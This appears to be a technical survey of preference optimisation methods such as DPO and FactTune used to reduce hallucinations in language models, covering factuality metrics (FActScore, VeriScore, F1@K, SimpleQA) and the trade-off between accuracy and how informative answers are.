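# Preference optimisation against hallucination in language models, and its effect on how informative answers are

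## How preference optimisation works and how correct and informative answers are measured

Preference optimisation trains a language model to make preferred answers more likely than dispreferred ones. Developers use it mainly to make models helpful and safe. Researchers have also used it to try to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the evidence. They rank several answers to the same question by correctness and train the model to favour the highest-ranked ones.

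Answers are hard to rank when one is more accurate and the other more informative. For example, one biography may contain 24 true statements and six false ones, while another contains six true statements and no false ones. People can reasonably disagree about which is better. If training always favours the shorter biography, the model may end up making fewer false claims partly because it makes fewer claims overall.

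### From imitation to preferences

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers usually train such a model in stages, which *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) summarises. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with suitable replies. Both stages teach the model to imitate text, because the loss, the number that training reduces, is low when the model gives high probability to the words that somebody wrote.

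Training a model to imitate text does not specifically favour true answers. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always correct, but its loss is very high if the training text contains any other wording. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, will probably have a much lower loss, even though it will sometimes name the wrong place.

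Learning from preferences replaces the example answer with a comparison. In the older form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such marks to give any answer a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the goal, a quantity $J$ that training should make as large as possible:

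$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts and the answers the model writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

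Without the penalty, training can find odd answers that the reward model scores too highly, because a reward model is only accurate for answers similar to the ones it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model's answers varied, and that without it the model might produce only a single high-scoring reply.

A formula is also needed to connect rewards with the marks people make. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

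$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$, the chosen answer, to $y_l$, the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

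### The DPO loss and what one step does

RLHF is expensive and often unstable, since it needs a separate reward model and a steady supply of new answers during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids both. It starts from the fact that the penalised goal above has a known best solution for any reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

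The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

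The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the first term, which anyone can compute from the two models. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, it reads

$$u(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the answer's implicit reward: it measures how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the reference model did. The DPO loss puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and averages over all $N$ preference pairs:

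$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward pulls ahead of the rejected answer's.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss for every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The step is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Its size is proportional to $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen answer's, which equals 0.5 at the start, approaches 1 when the rejected answer's reward is much higher, and drops to 0.12 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the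 model degenerate.

Training often does not make the chosen answer more likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and that gap can widen while both answers become less likely. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that training lowers the log probability of the chosen answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. The gap, scaled by $\beta$, is then $0.1\times(25-5)=2$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13.

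Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it by training small models with DPO on a single prompt whose two answers were one token each. When the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers also fall on test data, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs.

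The chosen answer can lose probability during DPO training partly because it resembles the rejected one. The more alike the model's internal representations of the two answers are, the more probability the chosen one tends to lose. Pairs ranked by correctness therefore call for some care, because two biographies of the same person may share most of their content and differ in a handful of dates and names. DPO does widen the gap in probability between two such answers, but the freed probability may go to answers that nobody ranked.

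Two other methods recur in work on hallucination. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, does not need pairs of answers. Each answer has a single label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss compares its implicit reward with a baseline estimated from the model's answers in general. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of new answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it.

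DPO and KTO are usually offline, meaning that they train on answers collected beforehand, while GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers the model produces as it learns. None of their formulas includes a term for truth, so truth affects training only through how the preferred answer is chosen in DPO, how answers are labelled good or bad in KTO, and how rewards are assigned in GRPO.

### Scoring long answers

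A biographical paragraph can be right about a birthplace and wrong about a prize, so labelling the whole paragraph true or false says little about how accurate it is. The standard method is to check each claim separately. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. A search then finds evidence for each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. This gives the total number of claims, $T$, and the number of supported claims, $S$. Three versions of this procedure are common, and they differ in which claims they count and where they look for evidence.

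*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the factual accuracy of biographies written by language models. It breaks each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts that the model answered. Based on human annotation, ChatGPT scored 58.3%. It declined 14% of the prompts and gave about 35 facts per answer on the rest.

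SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extends the idea beyond biographies and replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. After splitting a response into claims, it adds two steps: it rewrites vague references, so that "his film" becomes the film of a named person, and drops claims that seem irrelevant. Researchers adapt SAFE freely. *FactAlign* (2024), for example, kept the procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money.

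Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced VeriScore in *VERISCORE*, objecting that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including statements that nobody could check or would want to. Their examples from SAFE include "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it needs no rewriting step, and it searches Google for each claim. Annotators comparing the claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

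VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When human annotators checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted. The results were inconclusive for most of the rest. The procedure is still used, now with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

From $S$ and $T$ come the measures themselves. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

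$$P=\frac{S}{T}$$

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call the number of correct facts in an answer, $S$, its detail level. They distinguish it from length because a model can lengthen an answer with false claims or padding without changing $S$.

Recall ought to be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, but nobody has a list of every fact worth stating about a person or a country. The usual substitute picks a number $K$ of supported claims that counts as enough:

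$$R_K=\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

F1@K then combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low:

$$F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}\quad\text{if } S>0,\qquad F_1@K=0\quad\text{if } S=0$$

The two biographies from the beginning show how precision and F1@K can rank the same answers differently. With $K=20$, answer A has 24 supported claims out of 30, so its precision is 0.80, its recall is 1 (because 24 exceeds $K$) and its F1@K is 0.89. Answer B has six supported claims out of six, so its precision is 1.00, but its recall is only 6/20, or 0.30, and its F1@K is 0.46. A preference pair built on precision would therefore train the model towards B, while one built on F1@K would train it towards A.

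The ranking of real models can also change with the measure used. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0.

The choice of $K$ strongly affects F1@K scores. With a $K$ of 7 or less, answer B would beat answer A on F1@K too. When $K$ rises from 64 to 178, GPT-4 Turbo's score on LongFact falls from 95.0 to 66.4. SAFE's developers based $K$ on the answer lengths that people prefer. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims that a pool of models produced for each kind of prompt, which ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact.

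While an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, F1@K simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is supported exceeds half the current score. Answer B scores 0.46, so any claim with more than a 23% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. A model trained on F1@K alone could therefore gain by adding statements that are more likely false than true, at least until it has nearly $K$ supported claims. Precision has the opposite fault, because dropping every claim but the safest one can only help. Both measures would therefore be skewed as measures of quality even if the automatic checkers made no errors.

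### Scoring short answers

For questions with one right answer, the counting is simpler. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, with three grades that other tests have copied. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the answer is hedged. It is not attempted if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, as with "I don't know".

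Overall accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers. The difference matters for models that often decline to answer. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%. But Claude left 35% of questions unattempted, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, so its accuracy on attempted questions was higher, at 44.5% compared with about 38%.

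Wei and colleagues combine the two figures into an F-score, again a harmonic mean, and point out that it can reward guessing. They suggest an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for no attempt, and subtracts $p$ points for a wrong answer. With $p=9$, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right. Choosing $p$ means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with not answering.

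### Four ways to lose information

An answer is informative if it gives much correct and relevant information. Training can reduce this in at least four ways. A model asked for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma might give fewer facts, give less precise ones (such as that he was born in the 1950s rather than in 1955), drift into true statements about the history of the cello, or decline to write the biography. The measures for long answers detect only some of these losses.

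| What the answer loses | Precision S/T | Detail level S | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer facts | Same or higher, if the weakest claims go first | Falls, if any of the lost facts were correct | Usually falls once S is well below K |
| Coarser facts | Same or higher | Same or higher | Same or higher |
| Less relevant facts | Same or higher, if the new claims are safe ones | Same or higher | Same or higher |
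| No answer | Undefined, as there are no claims | Zero | Zero |

Scoring a long text by its supported claims does not penalise coarse facts, because each supported claim counts as one however little it says. "Born in the 1950s" earns as much as "born in 1955", and it is easier to get right. Short-answer tests are stricter. Under SimpleQA's definitions, giving only the year when the question asks for a day, month and year counts as a non-attempt. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) list incomplete answers under "incorrect", and answers too vague to make a factual claim under "not attempted". Either way, the model gets no credit for the part it got right.

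Irrelevant facts go unpenalised for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues saw a model in training answer "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then giving many correct facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) calls such true but off-topic statements filler claims. The human annotators for FActScore could mark a fact as irrelevant, which lowered the score, but the automatic version checks only whether Wikipedia supports it. SAFE's relevance check is meant to remove filler claims, though Song and colleagues found that it also removed verifiable ones.

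Refusals are easier to see in F1@K than in other measures. FActScore leaves unanswered prompts out of its average, so a model that declines the hard ones can raise its score without learning anything, just as it can raise its accuracy on attempted questions. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. In their own results, for example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision on 500 biographies, but GPT-4 averaged 61 facts per answer and ChatGPT 37.

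## Ranking a model's own answers by correctness

The basic recipe for using DPO against hallucination comes from Tian and colleagues, who called it FactTune. They wanted to avoid human labels because of the cost. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one model-written biography, and labels for 505 biographies cost about $2,000. FactTune uses automatic scores instead, in four steps:

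1. Sample several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score each answer for truth, for example by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
3. Pair up the answers to the same prompt and mark the higher-scoring one in each pair as chosen. Discard ties.
4. Fine-tune the model on all the sampled answers, then train it with DPO on the pairs.

A prompt with $n$ answers gives up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a few hundred prompts give enough pairs for training. Tian and colleagues used biographies of 288 well-known people, with ten answers each, for at most 12,960 pairs. Their medical data covered 150 conditions, with six questions about each (such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?") and six answers per question, for at most 13,500 pairs. They tested the trained models on 125 other people and 100 other conditions.

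Training a model on its own ranked answers can only make it more likely to write the better of the answers it already writes. This adds no knowledge, so if all ten of the model's biographies of a person give the wrong birthplace, the model cannot learn the right one from any pair of them.

### Scoring by Wikipedia and scoring by confidence

One version, FactTune-FS, scores answers with FActScore. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a small fine-tuned model checks them against a reference text, so this method only works for topics that have a reliable one.

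The other versions use a model's own confidence, so they rely on the model being calibrated. In a calibrated model, for example, 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence are true. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". The question has to be precise, because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might answer "basketball" half the time and so seem unsure about the cello. Llama-1 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, then answers the question 20 times, and matching answers are grouped by a simple comparison of their words.

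Suppose that the question is when Yo-Yo Ma was born, and that 14 of the 20 answers are 1955 and six are 1953. FactTune-MC (maximum confidence) takes the share of the largest group, 0.7. FactTune-EC (expected confidence) adds up the squares of all the shares:

$$0.7^2+0.3^2=0.49+0.09=0.58$$

Suppose a model answers a question with 1955 with probability 0.7 and 1953 with probability 0.3. If the model is calibrated, each answer is correct with the same probability that the model gives it, so the model's chance of answering correctly is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The score of a whole biography is the average of this chance over its claims.

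Both confidence scores measure how sure the model is about a question, regardless of which answer the biography gave. A biography that gives 1953 as the birth year gets the same 0.58 for that claim as one that gives 1955. Training on these scores therefore teaches the model to write about things it is sure of, and only indirectly to get them right.

### What FactTune did to errors and detail

The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer, as counted by FActScore. SFT is the fine-tuned model before DPO, and Llama-2-Chat is a chat model that Meta trained with human preferences.

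| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT | 13.54 | 6.54 | 9.96 | 6.86 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.51 | 3.74 | 12.60 | 4.18 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 9.74 | 2.42 | 11.51 | 5.56 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-EC | 10.84 | 3.28 | 11.52 | 6.56 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.41 | 6.30 | 9.61 | 6.69 |
| Llama-2, SFT | 13.47 | 6.49 | 10.68 | 6.22 |
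| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 19.32 | 2.76 | 13.29 | 2.97 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.74 | 3.51 | 12.94 | 5.26 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-EC | 12.68 | 3.69 | 12.80 | 5.19 |

With Wikipedia scoring, both models made fewer errors and gave more correct facts than their SFT versions on both tasks. Confidence scoring had a similar but weaker effect on medical answers. On biographies, it reduced errors partly by leaving out content. FactTune-MC removed 63% of Llama-1's errors but also 28% of its correct facts.

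Precision does not reflect this loss. Tian and colleagues report 81.9% precision for Llama-1 biographies with FactTune-MC and 81.2% with FactTune-FS, although the FactTune-FS biographies average about five more correct facts. With $K=20$, the averages in the table give an F1@K of about 0.76 for FactTune-FS, 0.68 for the SFT model and 0.61 for FactTune-MC, so by that measure confidence scoring made the biographies worse than the SFT model's.

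FactTune-FS's reported reductions in error rate, compared with Llama-2-Chat, are 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions. The published averages support the medical figure, but for biographies they show a 47% reduction, from 22.6% for Llama-2-Chat to 12.0% for FactTune-FS. Llama-2-Chat gave about two more correct facts per biography than FactTune-FS, so whether FactTune reduced detail depends on which model it is compared with.

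The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues started from Llama-2-Chat, which is closer to what a developer would do. For each biography, FactTune-FS lowered errors from 6.30 to 4.38 and correct facts from 21.41 to 20.02. On medical questions, FactTune-MC increased correct facts but also raised errors from 6.69 to 7.21. Training on one topic helped a little on the other. A chat model trained only on medical answers made 5.45 errors per biography.

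FactTune-FS uses FActScore for both training and testing, so a model could learn to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To check for this, Tian and colleagues had people count the errors in 25 answers from each of two Llama-1 models. By the human count, accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as FActScore measured. Accuracy on medical questions rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 by FActScore. The sample is small, but most of the improvement seems to be real.

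The style also changed, and Tian and colleagues describe the new answers as somewhat terser. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, judged FactTune-EC more fluent than the SFT model in 80% of 100 comparisons, but FactTune-FS in only 33%. In an earlier version of the paper, which used smaller test sets, they noted simpler sentences, fewer casual phrases and biographies that gave facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 answers. One sample biography, of the film-maker Greta Gerwig, lists the same two films twice.

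### How ordinary training adds false claims

FactTune trains a model for one kind of prompt at a time, but developers usually train on a wide mix of instructions. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how this broader training affects accuracy. They trained Llama-2 70B in two common stages, first with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written replies, then with DPO on pairs of the model's own answers. The SFT model itself had ranked these answers by how well they followed the instruction.

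With five example biographies in the prompt, the base model wrote 15.3 correct and 13.5 false facts per biography. After SFT it wrote 21.1 correct and 26.8 false ones, and after DPO 24.6 and 35.0. Only about 30% of the facts that each stage added were correct. Yet judged by win rate alone, DPO looked like a clear improvement. The DPO model beat the SFT model in 72.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 general instructions with a GPT-4 model as judge.

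Lin and colleagues attribute the DPO part of this to the reward. Judges of helpfulness tend to prefer long, detailed answers, and a single score for overall quality gives little weight to truth. After DPO, the average biography was 22% longer. Meta's much more heavily trained Llama-2-Chat 70B had the same problem, with 43.6 false facts per biography.

The pattern was less uniform on other prompts. Lin and colleagues also tested 241 fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval (Alpaca Fact) and 141 prompts from the FAVA dataset. Ordinary DPO increased the number of false facts on both, but on Alpaca Fact the number of correct facts grew by a larger proportion, so precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%.

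### When better training answers make a worse model

An obvious remedy is to train on more accurate answers from another source. Lin and colleagues tried this in a pilot study on biographies with the smaller Llama-2 7B. They got the more accurate answers through retrieval, giving the model relevant documents to read while it wrote. They trained models on either these answers or ones the model had written without documents, then tested them on biographies of 183 people without giving them documents.

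| Llama-2 7B | Precision | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval answers | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with retrieval answers as chosen, its own as rejected | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

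The retrieval answers were far more accurate than the model's own answers, but training on them produced less accurate models. The difference between the trained models was small for SFT and very large for DPO. Ranking the model's own answers, as FactTune does, was the only form of training in the pilot that improved on the base model.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the retrieval answers that the model does not know. Because it cannot reproduce such facts reliably, it may instead learn to make claims of the same kind. The DPO result could also arise because every rejected answer in those pairs was written by the model and every chosen one came from another source. The model can then reduce the loss by moving away from its usual way of writing, whether or not what it wrote was true. When both answers come from the same model, they differ less in style, so the main difference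 between them is more likely to be whether they are true.

### The effect of unfamiliar facts

Experiments on fine-tuning support the first explanation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

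The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. At that point, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 97.5% for a model trained on facts it had partly known.

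The harm grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Across all the runs, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula for test accuracy in percent:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two quantities count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Removing the unknown examples prevented most of the damage without lowering the best score.

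Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in the newer model families Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the new facts.

Experiments with invented facts suggest that the model forgot things because new facts interfered with stored facts about similar things. Lack of room in the model is an unlikely cause. Learning that a made-up city called "Bergadena" is in Greece led the model to make mistakes about real cities, such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

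Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving away from the probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. They compare this penalty to the divergence penalty in preference optimisation. Training on a model's own answers probably helps for a related reason, since the model already gives those answers a fair probability and needs to change less.

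These two studies explain why a model makes mistakes about things it used to know. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied questions the model could never answer. They propose that a model cannot learn the right reply to each unfamiliar training question, but can lower its loss by learning what replies to such questions look like, and then gives that kind of reply to any unfamiliar question.

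In multiple-choice tests with Llama-2 7B, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. The model's answers to unfamiliar test questions then drifted towards an even split between B and C. On trivia questions, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. By the same logic, a model trained on detailed biographies of people it knows little about should learn to write detailed biographies of other people it knows little about.

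Reward models are affected by the same problem. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama-2 7B, the model it was built on. The first scored claims on unfamiliar topics far too high. The second did not, because Llama's answers on those topics had mostly been wrong and received low scores in its training data. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second. For film and book plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

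Training with the second reward model produced answers with about as many true facts as training with the first, and far fewer false ones. The answers also became vaguer when the model had little information about the topic. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a fictional town and the two sisters who live there, while the model trained with the second reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

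Little of this evidence concerns DPO directly. Gekhman and colleagues studied only SFT and left DPO for future work, and Kaplan and colleagues also trained with SFT. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most of the research uses short questions that the model answers from memory. For long answers and DPO, the case for self-generated training data still depends heavily on Lin and colleagues' pilot.

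### FLAME's separate treatment of factual prompts

Lin and colleagues built their method, FLAME, on the result of the pilot. Accuracy matters for "Please give me a brief history of coffee" but not for "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon", so FLAME first prompts the SFT model to identify which instructions call for facts. It then changes both stages of training only for those instructions.

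In the SFT stage, FLAME replaces the human-written reply to each factual instruction with ten replies from the base model, prompted with five similar instructions and their human replies. The other instructions keep their human replies. In the DPO stage, the new SFT model writes four answers to each instruction and ranks them for helpfulness, as in ordinary training. For factual instructions, a checker with access to retrieved documents also finds the answers with the highest and lowest share of correct facts, and these form an extra pair. FLAME drops this pair if its answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness on a scale of one to five. This left 3,315 factuality pairs in one version of the training.

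Lin and colleagues tested every combination of ordinary and factual training stages on Llama-2 70B. The win rates compare each model with the model trained using only ordinary stages, which therefore scores 50%.

| SFT stage | DPO stage | Win rate | Biographies: precision | Biographies: correct / false facts | Alpaca Fact: precision | FAVA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
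| Ordinary | Factual | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Factual | Ordinary | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Factual | Factual | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Full FLAME raised precision by about six points on all three sets of prompts, with no loss in win rate. On biographies, it reduced false facts by 19% and slightly increased the number of correct ones. These scores come from Lin and colleagues' own tests.

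Applying DPO to an ordinary SFT model with only the factuality pairs gave 47.1% precision on biographies, but the number of correct facts fell to 19.8 and the win rate to 40.8%. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs for every instruction, including requests for stories, without sorting them first, precision on biographies rose by almost two points but the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%.

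FLAME reverses only part of the harm from ordinary training. None of the fine-tuned models matched the 53.1% precision that the base model reached when prompted with example biographies, and full FLAME still wrote twice as many false facts as that model. Some of the improvement came from writing less about obscure subjects. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinarily trained model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while a FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Both wrote at length about the much better-known actor Ji Sung.

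### Scoring without outside references

Wikipedia does not cover every subject, and checking claims one by one is slow, so other researchers have looked for better ways than FactTune's confidence measures for a model to score its own answers.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, asked the model directly whether its claims were true. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims and wrote a question for each. The model being trained then saw the question and the claim and had to pick "True" or "False". The probability it gave "True" was the claim's score, and the answer's score was the average over its claims. Unlike FactTune's confidence score, this score depends on the claim itself, so 1953 and 1955 can receive different scores.

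The models were overconfident when judging their own answers, so Zhang and colleagues added a training stage in which the model learns to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This stage uses about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tests. It requires the correct answers to those prompts, although the full method later scores biographies without a reference.

In biographies by Llama-2 7B, plain self-evaluation lowered false facts per biography from 12.65 to 11.17 and correct facts from 8.84 to 8.46. Adding the extra training stage raised correct facts to 12.12, but also raised false ones to 14.44. Precision was still highest with the extra stage, at 46.5% compared with 40.5% for the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with FactTune-MC, and its false facts rose to 16.16, whereas Tian and colleagues had seen them fall. Zhang and colleagues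 suggest that the results differ because they used far fewer training prompts.

Another approach counts how often the model repeats itself. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, sample 30 answers to each prompt and treat every sentence as one fact. A small text-matching model groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses one point for every other sentence. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

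This method, ACPO, needs no larger model and no correct answers. Building one pair takes 3.3 seconds, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracts and verifies every claim. This faster approach misses some detail, because two sentences that differ only in a date can easily end up in the same group.

ACPO raised precision in both models that Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested, but Llama-3 8B made more claims after training and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, made fewer. On biographies, Llama-3 8B's precision rose from 55.9% to 58.0% and its number of claims from 61 to 68, with about five more supported claims and two more unsupported ones. Phi-3-mini's precision rose from 41.7% to 51.8%, while its number of claims fell from 88 to 67, with about 19 fewer unsupported claims and two fewer supported ones.

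FactTune's confidence scores, self-evaluation and ACPO can all reward an error that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives 1953 as a birth year in 18 of 20 samples, but the true year is 1955. FactTune-MC scores the question at 0.9 and FactTune-EC at 0.82, and the model will probably also mark 1953 as true when asked. Under ACPO, a true sentence that appears in only one of the 30 answers loses a point, while a false sentence that appears in two gains one. Training on such scores makes the error more frequent, which raises the scores further.

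Zhang and colleagues tested how often a model scores a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Llama-2 7B did so 80% of the time on common-sense questions, but only 51% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and 53% on exam questions in medicine, where mistakes could be dangerous. The extra training stage raised the last two figures to 59% and 60%.

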